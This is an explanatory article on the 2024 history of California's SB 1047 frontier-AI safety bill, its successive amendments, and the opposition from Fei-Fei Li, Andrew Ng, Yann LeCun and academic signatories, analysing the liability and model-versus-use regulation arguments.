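# Academic opposition to California's SB 1047: Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng, Yann LeCun and university researchers

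## What SB 1047 required and how it changed during 2024

Senate Bill 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have put safety duties on the developers of the largest and most expensive artificial intelligence models. "Frontier" models are the most capable ones at a given time. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, wrote the bill and introduced it on February 7, 2024. The legislature passed it at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29.

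State AI laws of the period mostly dealt with harmful outputs, such as deepfakes or discriminatory decisions. SB 1047 dealt with how companies build and release the models themselves, and it caused more controversy than any other state effort, as Kohler (2024) wrote in *All Eyes on Sacramento* for the Carnegie Endowment. Three of the best-known AI researchers opposed it. Fei-Fei Li, codirector of Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute, created ImageNet, the image collection that helped start the deep-learning boom. Andrew Ng, who teaches at Stanford, co-founded the Google Brain research team and the online course company Coursera. Yann LeCun, a professor at New York University and then Meta's chief AI scientist, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing.

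Wiener and the legislature's committees amended SB 1047 ten times between March and August 2024, so an objection from May could concern wording that was no longer in the bill by September.

### Which models the bill covered

The final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), applied to "covered models". A new model was covered if its training used more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps) and that computing power cost more than $100 million. The cost was the developer's reasonable estimate, based on average cloud prices when training began, and did not include salaries or data.

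The smallest "computing cluster" the bill regulated could perform 10^20 operations per second. At full speed, such a cluster would take about eleven and a half days to reach the 10^26 threshold. Kohler traces that threshold to President Biden's executive order on AI. The European Union's AI Act has a comparable threshold ten times lower, at 10^25. In June 2024 the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) estimated that the most advanced models at the time had used roughly a tenth of the computing power the bill specified, so its duties would have fallen on the next generation of models.

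Because a model had to meet both tests, the price of computing affected which models the bill covered. The two thresholds coincide when a dollar buys 10^18 operations. At half that price, a developer could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations before spending $100 million. From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency could have changed the number of operations by regulation, but the dollar figures could have changed only with inflation unless the legislature acted.

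Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on additional data, which changes how the model behaves. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost above $10 million, would have created a new covered model and taken on a developer's duties for it. In *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin described the $10 million threshold as a permanent protection for people who adapt other developers' models, because anyone who spent less would have no obligations. Calvin was senior policy counsel at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which sponsored the bill with Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice.

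A "covered model derivative" was a copy or modified version of a covered model. The term included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies altered by means other than fine-tuning, for instance by removing safeguards. It included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, the definition excluded a copy fine-tuned for $50,000, even though it included exact copies. The June version had no such minimum cost, so the minimum may have been a drafting error. The original developer would still have had to consider cheap fine-tuning, because its test procedure had to address the risks of later modifications, which included fine-tuning of any size.

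These rules mattered most for open-weight models, whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. People in the 2024 debate often called these models "open source". Early versions of the bill defined an open-source model as one that is freely available and that people may freely modify and redistribute. The final text dropped that definition and imposed the same duties on developers whether or not they published the weights.

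SB 1047 used the term "critical harm" for the catastrophes it addressed. The term covered mass casualties from the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure that caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage, if a model carried out the attack or gave precise instructions for it. A third category was harm on the same scale from a model acting with limited human oversight, if the same conduct by a human would have been a serious enough crime. The last was "other grave harms" of comparable severity. The definition excluded harm from information that an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm that the developer's model had not caused or "materially enabled".

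### What developers had to do

Before training began, a developer had to secure the model against theft and misuse and build the ability to carry out a "full shutdown". The final text defined a full shutdown as stopping the training of the model and the operation of every copy and derivative under the developer's control. Critics called this requirement the "kill switch", a phrase the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) had used in its analysis for the April 2 hearing.

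The developer also had to write a safety and security protocol, on which much of the rest of the bill depended. The protocol had to set out the protections the developer would use, the tests for an unreasonable risk of critical harm, how those tests would account for later modifications, and the conditions for a full shutdown. Its requirements had to be specific enough for an outsider to tell whether the developer had followed them. The developer had to make senior staff responsible for compliance, publish a redacted copy, review the protocol every year, and give the state attorney general the full version on request.

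Before releasing the model, or using it for anything beyond training, evaluation and legal compliance, the developer had to assess whether it could cause or materially enable a critical harm. The developer had to keep test records detailed enough for others to repeat the tests, and take reasonable care to install safeguards and ensure that the model's actions could be traced back to the model. If an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model.

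The bill required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign a statement of compliance within 30 days of a model's release and every year after that. Starting January 1, 2026, it required developers to have an outside auditor check their compliance every year and to publish a redacted audit report. Developers also had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours. Theft or escape of a model's weights, failure of the controls on a model, and behavior that no user had requested counted as incidents only if they demonstrably raised the risk of a critical harm.

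The whistleblower rules were broader than the rest of the bill. A developer of a covered model could not prevent employees from reporting to the attorney general or the state Labor Commissioner, or punish them for it, if they had reasonable cause to believe that the company was breaking the safety rules. Employees were also protected if they believed that *any* AI model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if the model was too small for the bill to cover or the employer had broken no law. These protections extended to contractors and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. Companies also had to run an anonymous internal channel for complaints and send monthly updates to anyone who used it.

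The attorney general could sue for damages and court orders. Developers faced civil penalties for breaching the safety duties only in cases of actual harm, theft or an imminent threat to public safety. Penalties could reach 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model for a first violation and 30 percent for a later one, or about $10 million and $30 million for a model just over the $100 million threshold.

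The bill also required operators of large computing clusters to identify customers who bought enough capacity to train a covered model, and to be able to shut off the resources those customers were using. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the Government Operations Agency's regulations. A consortium was to plan CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups.

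### The versions of 2024

LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) lists twelve printed versions of the bill, and the tracker LegiPlex (2024) gives the dates and votes. The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), had no cost test. It covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations and models that could reasonably be expected to perform similarly. Its main concept was "hazardous capability" rather than critical harm. A model had a hazardous capability if someone could use it to bring about one of the listed catastrophes in a way that would be significantly more difficult without it.

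That version also required a developer to assess, before training, whether it could make a "positive safety determination", meaning it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. A developer that could do so was exempt from most of the other duties. One way to qualify was to show that the planned model would score lower on every relevant benchmark than a smaller model that clearly had no such capability. In the April 16 text, the California Legislature renamed the determination the "limited duty exemption" and made it optional. The Senate passed the bill 32 to 1 on May 21, with the exemption and the similar-performance test still in it.

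Wiener narrowed the definition two weeks later. The June 5 text was the first to include the $100 million test, which models had to meet in addition to the 10^26 operations, and it dropped the similar-performance test. According to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, critics had worried that many models would soon pass 10^26 operations and that the performance test would eventually catch smaller models too. *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, a post on the forum LessWrong, identifies this as the change that "severely weakens" the bill.

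The June 20 amendments came from the Assembly's privacy committee, and Wiener accepted them at the June 18 hearing, according to the CalMatters transcript. Some tightened the bill. The committee removed the limited duty exemption, partly because the exemption required developers to vouch for a model that did not yet exist. It also required outside audits, at that point starting in 2028, and closed a loophole that would have let a developer copy its own model to other hardware and call the copy an exempt derivative. The committee loosened the bill by limiting the shutdown rule for derivatives to those the developer controlled, and by redefining "developer" as whoever does the initial training, or enough fine-tuning to produce a new covered model.

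The committee also changed the threshold for fine-tuning from 25 percent of the original training computation to a fixed 3 × 10^25 operations, but it doubted that the new number was right. According to leaked and possibly unreliable figures, GPT-4 was trained on 13 trillion tokens (the fragments of text a model processes), while OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens begins to change a model's behavior. The original developer would therefore remain responsible for a model even after far more retraining than is needed to change its behavior. To address this, the committee let a new state office, the Frontier Model Division, adjust the computing thresholds from 2027.

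The bill was amended again on July 3. The law firms Foley & Lardner (2024) and Orrick (2024) summarized it that month and quoted the same definition, with thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million. The July 3 version remained current until August 19, so people who criticized the bill in the first half of August were responding to that wording unless they had seen the coming changes.

The Assembly Appropriations Committee approved large changes to the bill on August 15. Calvin's overview lists them from the sponsors' side, and Campus Technology's press account, *California AI Regulation Bill Advances to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024), matches it on the main points. Wiener dropped the Frontier Model Division and moved its most important tasks to the Government Operations Agency, removed the perjury penalty for false certifications, and replaced the standard of "reasonable assurance"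 with "reasonable care". The amendments also added the $10 million fine-tuning threshold and required developers to publish redacted protocols, which the earlier version had them send only to the state.

After final amendments on August 22, the Assembly passed the bill on August 28 and the Senate agreed to the Assembly's changes the next day.

| Date in 2024 | Stage | What changed |
|---|---|---|
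| February 7 | Wiener introduces the bill | Covers models above 10^26 operations or of similar performance; no cost test; "positive safety determination" |
| April 16 | Amendments in the Senate | Optional "limited duty exemption" replaces the positive safety determination |
| May 21 | Senate passes the bill, 32–1 | Text of May 16; still no cost test |
| June 5 | Wiener's amendments in the Assembly | $100 million cost test arrives; similar-performance test goes |
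| June 20 | Privacy committee's amendments | No more exemption; "critical harm" replaces "hazardous capability"; fixed fine-tuning threshold; compulsory audits; narrower shutdown rule |
| July 3 | Further Assembly amendments | Same thresholds for new models; text in print until August 19 |
| August 19 | Appropriations Committee's amendments | "Reasonable care"; $10 million fine-tuning test; no Frontier Model Division or perjury penalty; narrower civil penalties |
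| August 28–29 | Assembly passes the bill, 48–16; Senate agrees, 30–9 | Final text, including the amendments of August 22 |
| September 29 | Newsom vetoes the bill | No new text; the bill does not become law |

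## Who objected, when, and in which documents

Academic opposition to SB 1047 grew between June and September 2024. Ng, LeCun and Li each objected individually, and researchers at the University of California, Caltech and elsewhere signed three group letters. The bill kept changing during this time, and most of their statements probably date from the seven weeks or so between the July 3 text and the large August amendments.

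### Ng, LeCun and Li

Ng devoted two of his opening letters in *The Batch*, the newsletter of his company DeepLearning.AI, to SB 1047 that summer. The first, *Blenders Versus Bombs, or Why California's Proposed AI Law is Bad for Everyone* (2024), mentions the Senate vote "in May", so he probably wrote it in June. In it he attacks the term "hazardous capability", which dropped out of the bill on June 20. He must have been responding to either the text the Senate had passed or Wiener's June 5 revision. He asked readers to speak out against the bill because he thought lawmakers should regulate the uses of AI and leave the technology itself alone. He said he saw many faults in the bill and would discuss only one.

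Ng's second letter led the issue headed *AI’s Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions, Amazon’s Agent Builders, Claude’s UI Advance* (2024). By then he was working from a newer draft, either the June 20 or the July 3 text. He quotes the phrase "critical harms", which first appeared on June 20, and objects to the perjury penalty and the Frontier Model Division, which were both removed on August 19. The issue also reports that Amazon had hired most of the staff of the startup Adept, which suggests it was published in early July. Ng argued that developers could not be sure how to comply with such a vague law, and that open-source contributors without money for lawyers and auditors would suffer most. He said he would welcome other measures instead, including a ban on nonconsensual deepfake pornography and more spending on safety research.

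Ng referred readers to Context Fund, a group founded by Chris Lengerich that campaigned against the bill, for more on the legal risks. Context Fund's *Impacts Analysis of California's SB 1047* combines argument with quotations from dozens of critics, including academics who never wrote an essay on the subject. One of them, UC Berkeley engineering and computer science professor Ben Recht, saw "absolutely no need" for the bill and expected it to strengthen companies that were already powerful.

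LeCun argued against the bill in short social media posts from July on. Context Fund quotes him as saying, "Policy makers should not listen to fringe AI doomers." He mentions no provision of the bill in that line, so it cannot be matched to a version. The July 3 text was current for the first weeks of his posts.

On August 6, when the July 3 version of the bill was current, *Fortune* published Li's op-ed *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill...* (2024). Li argued that the bill, though well-meaning, would punish developers, shackle open-source work and cripple academic research, while doing nothing about harms such as bias and deepfakes. She wrote, "I am not anti-AI governance," and addressed Wiener directly, offering to work with him on different legislation.

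Four other senior academics endorsed the bill the next day. In *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2024) told Newsom and the leaders of both houses that SB 1047 was the "bare minimum" for effective regulation. Yoshua Bengio of the Université de Montréal and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun. Lawrence Lessig teaches law at Harvard, and Stuart Russell teaches computer science at UC Berkeley. Their letter did not mention Li and mostly answered arguments from investors and startups. On August 12, The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024) listed Bengio and Hinton among the bill's supporters and Li among its opponents.

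### The August researchers' statement and the Caltech letter

The first group letter from academics came out in the same week as Li's op-ed. The California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber), which lobbied against the bill, reported it on August 9. Context Fund, which also opposed the bill, gives the letter's title as "Academic Researcher Concerns Re: SB-1047". The full text is hard to find, and the letter is known mostly from the passages that these two opponents quoted.

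CalChamber and Context Fund give slightly different accounts of who signed. CalChamber lists faculty, postdocs and graduate students from seven University of California campuses (Berkeley, Davis, Los Angeles, Riverside, San Diego, Santa Barbara and Santa Cruz), but only postdocs and graduate students from the University of Southern California and Stanford. Context Fund counts 43 academics in California, 21 academics elsewhere and 6 people from industry, for a total of 70. The signatories from outside California may have joined after August 9, or CalChamber may have left them out. Neither account separates professors from students among the 43 or identifies the organizers.

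The signatories argued that the bill would do broad damage to research and the economy "in the service of questionable, unscientific, and hypothetical public benefits". They called their perspective "researcher-centric". According to CalChamber, their main worries were that companies would release fewer open models, that AI risk forecasting had no scientific basis, and that the "near-term carve outs" for open-weight models were insufficient. The last phrase suggests that they knew the bill would spare existing open models and were worried about later ones. They wrote while the July 3 text was current.

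CalChamber's article told members that SB 1047 required a "positive safety determination" before training, but that requirement had been removed in April. The passages quoted from the researchers' statement give no sign that they made the same mistake, though the article's readers saw them beside an outdated description of the bill. A later CalChamber text, carried by Public Now, cites the researchers again, next to Nancy Pelosi's August 16 statement against the bill.

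Like the August statement, the Caltech letter is known through quotation, but even less is on record about it. The sources that quote it give no date, organizers or number of signatures. Context Fund lists it as "Caltech Personnel and Alumni: Opposition to SB 1047", so some of the people behind it no longer worked or studied at Caltech. The signatories said that "burdensome and unrealistic regulations" would threaten their ability to do research.

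Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) quotes the Caltech researchers as calling a very high degree of confidence in a model's safety "virtually impossible" to reach. It also notes that the bill still asked developers for "reasonable assurance" when the researchers' letter came out, so the letter must be older than the August 19 text.

### Ng's TIME essay and the September veto letter

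Ng's next statement, the TIME essay *The Problem With California's SB 1047* (2024), appeared on August 29, the day the Senate gave the bill its final approval. In it he argued that enacting the bill would be a grave mistake. The final text no longer included the perjury penalty or the Frontier Model Division, which his July letter had attacked. His first objection still applied, because the bill regulated models rather than their uses, and he repeated it after the veto in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source* (2024).

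*Please Veto Senate Bill 1047*, a September open letter to Newsom about the bill's final text, is the only one of these documents whose signatories anyone can check by name. The web page gives its last update as "September 16, 2023", which must be an error for 2024, because the bill did not exist in 2023. The body of the letter is about 150 words long and cites no section of the bill. The signatories argued that SB 1047 would stifle open-source AI, investment and small business, and that it was not grounded in evidence.

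The September letter does not identify its organizers, but part of its wording comes from an earlier open letter by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), which Fortune (2024) quoted in July. In it, the firm warned that the bill would have "a downstream chilling effect" on investment and on the entrepreneurship "that makes California what it is today". The September letter repeats the passage almost exactly, 26 words in a row, and changes only the ending, to "makes California a leader". Two a16z partners and the chief technology officer of the firm's cryptocurrency arm signed it alongside the professors. The shared wording does not prove that a16z organized the letter, because anyone could have copied a public text.

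The page lists 228 numbered signatures, but four people appear twice: Mike Maples of the investment firm Floodgate, and Ron Williams, Bryan Vann and Dean Gebert of the AI company Kindo. Of the 224 distinct signatories, 21 (a little over 9 percent) give a university or university institute as their affiliation.

| Affiliation given | Faculty | Students | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of California | 5 | 3 | 0 | 8 |
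| Stanford | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Universities outside California | 4 | 4 | 3 | 11 |
| All universities | 10 | 8 | 3 | 21 |

The five UC faculty members are Ion Stoica, Joseph Gonzalez and Matei Zaharia of Berkeley, William Wang of Santa Barbara and Xin Eric Wang of Santa Cruz. The three Berkeley professors head the list, which would have made the letter look more academic than it was to anyone who read only the first few names. The fourth signatory is a startup founder, and most of the rest are founders, executives, engineers and investors. Seven signatories came from the image-model company Black Forest Labs, almost as many as from the whole University of California. Fourteen came from think tanks and advocacy groups, including five from the Abundance Institute.

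LeCun was the 208th signatory and listed himself as a professor at New York University. He was also Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, so a count of signatories by affiliation depends on which job each one chose to list. Li and Ng did not sign.

These numbers are also approximate because people joined through a web form and described themselves. Some left the affiliation blank or entered "N/A", and a few gave only a first name, so the list may include academics whom the count misses. Arun Rao, an adjunct professor at UCLA, and John Murzaku, a doctoral student at Stony Brook University, have messages to the governor on the page but no numbered entries. Adding them would bring the total to 23 university affiliations, nine of them from UC. Rao's message begins with nearly the same sentence as Gonzalez's, so one may have borrowed from the other, or both from a common text.

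| Date in 2024 | Statement | Audience | Text of the bill at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probably June | Ng's first letter | Readers of *The Batch* | May 16 or June 5 |
| Probably early July | Ng's second letter | Readers of *The Batch* | June 20 or July 3 |
| From July | LeCun's posts | His followers on social media | July 3, then the August texts |
| August 6 | Li's op-ed | Readers of *Fortune*, and Wiener | July 3 |
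| Week of August 5 | August researchers' statement | The public, as an open letter | July 3 |
| Before August 19 | Caltech letter | Not recorded | A text requiring "reasonable assurance" |
| August 29 | Ng's essay | Readers of TIME | Final text |
| By September 16 | September veto letter | Newsom | Final text |

### What the signatures show about academic opinion

The August signatories acted as individuals, though they introduced themselves as "students and faculty of the University of California", which could be mistaken for the university's own view. No evidence found so far shows that the university took an institutional position on SB 1047. Stanford's Human-Centered AI Institute came closer to acting as a body, since Ng thanked it and Li after the veto for having "connected with politicians".

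Experts at UC Law San Francisco disagreed about the bill in the school's *Cal AI Safety Bill Expert Advisory*, which gathered their opinions in early September 2024. Zac Henderson, who advises on AI law and policy, worried that the administrative burden would fall hardest on small companies and reduce competition. Tal Niv, the school's director of applied innovation, called the bill a "forward-thinking approach" to an urgent need but said it carried risks as well as opportunities.

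Industry groups cited the academics as a bloc. In August, the trade association NetChoice (2024) and seven other organizations urged Newsom to veto the bill, saying that its opponents included "academics from world-leading universities". The claim was accurate, but its footnote cites a page of quotations from Context Fund, which also signed the letter.

Other academics supported the bill. In early September, a group that included Lessig publicly backed it as a "solid step forward" while admitting that it did not address every risk, according to Axios' *Employees at top AI firms back California's AI bill* (2024). After the veto, the bill's sponsors counted over 70 academic researchers among its supporters, according to the forum post *SB 1047 was vetoed but public commentary now can assist* (2024).

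That is close to the 64 academics on the August statement, and the difference means little. Both figures count only people who chose to sign, and many researchers may never have seen either list. Nobody polled AI researchers in a way that could show what the rest thought, so the signatures don't establish where the field stood. Some departments were divided. At Berkeley, Russell wrote to the governor in favor of the bill, while Stoica, Gonzalez and Zaharia asked for a veto.

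## Liability for misuse, and whether to regulate models or their uses

Ng's main objection to SB 1047 was that it regulated AI models when it should have regulated their uses. This objection applied to every version of the bill. His other major complaint, that developers could not tell what the bill required of them, depended much more on each version's wording.

### Motors, blenders and bombs

Ng bases his argument in *Blenders Versus Bombs* on a distinction between technologies and applications. A technology is a tool with many uses, and an application is a specific product built with it to meet a particular need. An electric motor, for example, is a technology that can be used in applications such as blenders, electric cars, dialysis machines and guided bombs.

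He then imagined a law that made motor manufacturers liable whenever anyone used a motor to do harm. No manufacturer could prevent that, so they would all either close or sell motors too small to be useful. The law might stop some guided bombs, but it would also eliminate blenders and dialysis machines. Regulating applications avoids this problem, because a government can write safety rules for blenders and ban certain munitions without restricting motors.

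Ng thought AI developers were in the same position as the motor manufacturers because they could not reliably prevent misuse. Anyone who has the weights of an open model can fine-tune away its training to refuse harmful requests, and he knew of no defense against this. Developers of closed models don't release the weights, but users get around the refusals with "jailbreaks", prompts written for that purpose. He cited research by the AI company Anthropic on one such attack that is hard to defend against. A law that made developers potentially liable for a $500 million disaster caused by someone else would therefore require something that no developer could guarantee.

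In his TIME essay, Ng added that a computer manufacturer cannot guarantee that no criminal will use its machines to hack a bank, and that a pencil maker cannot guarantee that its pencils won't be used for illegal writing. He also softened his claim from the first letter, that safety was a property of applications and not of technologies. By August he said it depended "much more" on the application than on the technology. The second version is easier to defend, but it leaves room for some rules on models. As examples of good regulation, he gave two measures unrelated to catastrophes, a US Senate bill that would let victims of deepfake pornography sue and federal action against fake product reviews.

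Li wrote that if someone misused a model, SB 1047 would hold both that person and the original developer liable, and that no developer could predict every possible use. Ng's version of this objection is harder to answer, because a developer may foresee a misuse and still be unable to stop it.

### The essay Ng relied on

Ng credited the idea that safety is not a property of models to the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In *AI safety is not a model property*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argued that a model lacks the context to tell whether its output will be misused. A phishing email, for example, looks like any other work email, with an urgent deadline and a link to click. The malicious part is the web page behind the link, which the model never sees, so a developer could stop a model from writing phishing emails only by stopping it from writing emails altogether.

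They reasoned the same way about biological weapons, which SB 1047 did address. Most of what a bioterrorist would ask a model is ordinary synthetic biology, so a model would have to refuse all bioengineering requests to be certain of never helping. In their view the information was already on the internet, and the hard parts were getting materials, growing the pathogen safely and spreading it. They concluded that the main defenses against misuse belong outside the model, at the points where attackers use its output, like the email scanners that catch phishing.

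Ng left out several of their qualifications. They were writing mainly about misuse and thought the argument applied less strongly to accidents and other failures. They also made exceptions for some misuse, such as AI-generated child sexual abuse material, which is harmful whatever anyone does with it. They still wanted models tested, as an early warning of what attackers could do, but wanted outsiders to lead the tests, because a developer that finds its model useful to hackers and cannot prevent it would have to admit to releasing it anyway, which gives it a reason not to look.

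Ng cited Narayanan and Kapoor in a letter opposing SB 1047, which tried to make developers bear some of the costs of harmful uses. At the end of their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that developers should morally bear some of these costs, since they profit from the beneficial uses, but that the law had no tool to make them do so. They called fixing this "the great challenge of AI policy". The essay does not discuss SB 1047, and their argument doesn't mean they supported it. They thought the 10^26 threshold was rather arbitrary, and they proposed a legal duty for anyone who hosts a model to monitor and report misuse.

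Cullen O'Keefe (2024) questioned the slogan itself in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, arguing that some safety measures make sense at the level of the model and others at the level of the system or the setting in which people use it, and that blanket statements against either are unhelpful. One of SB 1047's categories of critical harm supports this view, because it covered damage done by a model itself with little human oversight. Such harm may involve no misuse at all, and a motor is a poor comparison because it does not choose what to do.

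### How well the motor analogy fits the bill

Ng imagined a law that would make motor manufacturers liable for any harm anyone did with their motors. SB 1047 was much narrower. It would have covered only harms at least as serious as mass casualties or $500 million in damage, and a developer would have broken the law only by failing in a duty of its own, such as testing the model or installing safeguards.

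The "hazardous capability" test in the version of the bill Ng criticized also excluded harms that were about as easy to cause without a covered model. A motor would not have counted as hazardous under that test, because a bomb maker can buy one anywhere.

The wording was less favorable to developers by the time Li wrote. In June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection had deleted the comparison because, under it, the bill might not have applied to a robot that went on a stabbing spree, since its maker could just as easily have used a knife. The committee left only an exclusion for harm from publicly accessible information. From then until August, a developer might have been held responsible for a harm that its model had "enabled" only slightly. The August amendments changed "enabled" to "materially enabled".

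Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and professor emeritus at New York University, instead compared AI to explosives in *The misguided backlash against California's SB-1047*. Explosives also have good and bad uses, and governments regulate how companies make them, whom they sell to and what they must report. Marcus accused Ng of being happy for society to pay for half a billion dollars of damage, the way it once paid for pollution from chemical factories.

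Bengio (2024) replied to Li in *California's AI safety bill will protect consumers and innovation*, an op-ed that Wiener's office had helped to arrange. He compared AI with medicines, aircraft, food, cars and electrical appliances. He described the bill's duties as light and deliberately unprescriptive, because developers would assess their own risks, and he wanted the law to require what companies had already promised.

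Bengio's examples barely weaken Ng's argument. Cars and medicines are applications in Ng's sense, so he could accept strict rules for all of them and still oppose SB 1047. Marcus's example is better, because the law regulates explosives themselves before anyone decides how to use them. But explosives are dangerous in every use, while motors are not dangerous in most uses. Whether a very large AI model is more like an explosive or a motor depends on how much it would help someone cause a catastrophe, and the two sides disagreed about the evidence for that.

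Regulating applications also works less well for catastrophes than for deepfakes. Building a biological weapon is already a crime, and a person willing to do it is unlikely to obey another rule or be able to pay for the damage. Lawmakers therefore have to decide whether the people who supply the tools, including AI developers, should have to take precautions. Ng made a good case that developers cannot take perfect precautions, but that does not justify exempting them from taking any.

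Marcus also wrote Li an open letter. He quoted her sentence about predicting every use and replied that the bill did not require this, only "reasonable safeguards" against specific catastrophes. He pointed out that she said she favored AI governance but had suggested no way to deal with those catastrophes, and he asked her to reconsider.

Marcus was mostly right about the text. Li was partly right that the original developer could be liable for what others did, because the July 3 text made developers responsible for the risks of most modified copies. But they were liable only if they had broken a duty. Her worry about "budding coders and entrepreneurs" is harder to defend, because under the July text a person who fine-tuned a covered model took on a developer's duties only if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. That would cost $30 million if a dollar bought 10^18 operations.

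### Perjury, juries and the Frontier Model Division

Ng's second letter, *California's Proposed AI Safety Law Puts Developers at Risk*, criticized specific provisions. The bill required developers to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that they were complying, and to include an analysis of the critical harms their models might reasonably cause or enable. Ng asked how a team could swear to that analysis when leading researchers did not know what those harms were. The bill also required protections "appropriate" to the risks, and experts disagreed about what was appropriate. He expected some developers to hire expensive lawyers and others to stop releasing cutting-edge models.

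Ng's account of perjury was too alarming. As Brookings pointed out, people in California commit perjury only if they state something they know to be false, so an honest forecast that turns out wrong is not perjury. Ng seems to have known this, since he suggested that developers could rely on expert advice to show they had not meant to lie. The certification also had to assess the risk that the developer's own safety protocol would be insufficient, so an executive who signed it would not have been swearing that the model was safe.

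Brookings added that prosecutors rarely charge perjury and seldom win a conviction, though some people had warned that an ambitious prosecutor could abuse the provision. Executives might also have feared the provision more than the law justified and delayed releases as a result.

The June text of the bill stated that reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty", so the many critics who said developers had to prove or guarantee safety were wrong. The phrase's actual meaning was less clear. Brookings conceded that "reasonable assurance" was less well established than "reasonable care", which has centuries of court decisions behind it, and that it probably demanded more of developers. Critics could still fairly complain that nobody knew how much assurance short of certainty would be enough.

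The privacy committee also doubted whether the original developer could guarantee the safety of every copy below the fine-tuning threshold. "It is not clear that this is possible," the committee wrote in its analysis.

Ng also feared that developers would be judged in hindsight. A company might release a model with safeguards it believed were reasonable, and a few years later a prosecutor might persuade a jury that they were not. The June text partly addressed this concern by directing the Frontier Model Division to draft model jury instructions. One factor in them was how carefully the developer had measured the risks, as far as possible "given the state-of-the-art". California's Judicial Council was free to ignore the draft.

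The final text put four factors into the bill itself: the quality of the developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with the protocols of developers of similarly powerful models, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks. It also dropped the phrase about the state of the art. The factors were "relevant but not conclusive", so a jury would still have had plenty of freedom.

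Ng's strongest argument was about the Division's power to change the fine-tuning threshold. He called this power arbitrary, which was unfair, because the Division had to follow scientific literature and accepted standards, consult the open-source community, and go through a formal rule-making process. But the threshold had no minimum cost at the time, and the committee already suspected that it was too high, so the Division might well have lowered it. Small teams working on covered models could then have become "developers" and had to pay for audits.

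The August amendments dealt with much of the second letter, as this comparison of the texts shows:

| Ng's complaint | Text he was reading | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Developers risk prison over a certification | Annual certification under penalty of perjury | Annual signed statement to the attorney general; no perjury clause, though existing law on false documents applies |
| Nobody can be sure what is "reasonable" | "Reasonable assurance", with optional jury instructions | "Reasonable care", with four factors in the law |
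| An agency can pull in small teams | Frontier Model Division can move the fine-tuning threshold, which has no minimum cost | Government Operations Agency can move it, but the $10 million minimum is fixed |
| A small board is a target for lobbyists | Five members supervise the Division | No Division; nine members approve the agency's regulations |

In his TIME essay, Ng acknowledged that Wiener had removed criminal perjury and added the $10 million and $100 million thresholds, and called the bill "less bad" as a result. He did not mention the end of the Frontier Model Division or the new standard of care. He still thought the requirements were ambiguous and would force companies to hire "armies of lawyers".

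Supporters replied that developers already faced this kind of ambiguity, since negligence law expects everyone to take reasonable care. Brookings argued that the bill mostly clarified what reasonable care meant for the largest models. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who backed the bill, predicted in his clause-by-clause *Guide to SB 1047* that a company whose carelessness led to a catastrophe would probably lose a huge lawsuit with or without the bill. He thought its main additions were public safety plans and a clear right for the attorney general to sue.

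Courts apply the word "reasonable" every day, which is a good answer to anyone who finds it unworkable. That answer is weaker for misuse, because courts are often reluctant to hold a seller responsible for a stranger's deliberate crime, and in 2024 it was unclear how far a model developer's duty of care extended. SB 1047 would have settled part of that question in favor of liability, so it would have done more than restate existing law.

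### A stranger's fine-tuned copy, under the June and final texts

Suppose SB 1047 had become law. A company trains a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $120 million, and publishes the weights. A stranger downloads them and spends $2 million on fine-tuning, or about 2 × 10^24 operations at the same price per operation. The stranger then uses the fine-tuned model to attack a power grid, causing $600 million in damage.

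Under the June 20 text, the stranger would not be a "developer", having used only a fifteenth of the computing power needed to count as one. The stranger has therefore committed serious crimes under other laws but has no duties under SB 1047. The modified copy is a covered model derivative, so the company's duties extend to it. Before training, the company had to write a protocol that gave reasonable assurance against producing a model or derivative with an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Before release, it had to install reasonable safeguards, and it could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained.

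If the attorney general sued, the court would ask whether the company had met those duties and whether its model had enabled the attack with information that was not publicly accessible. The company could face damages and a civil penalty of up to 10 percent of its development costs other than labor. That maximum would be at least $12 million.

Under the final text, the stranger still owes nothing, because the fine-tuning cost less than $10 million, but the company is better protected. The attack counts as a critical harm only if the model carried it out or gave precise instructions for it. The court would also ask whether the model had *materially* enabled the attack. Calvin explained in his overview of the August amendments that the original developer would not be liable if the attacker could just as easily have built a dangerous model from scratch. The court would also use the four factors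 to decide whether the company had taken reasonable care.

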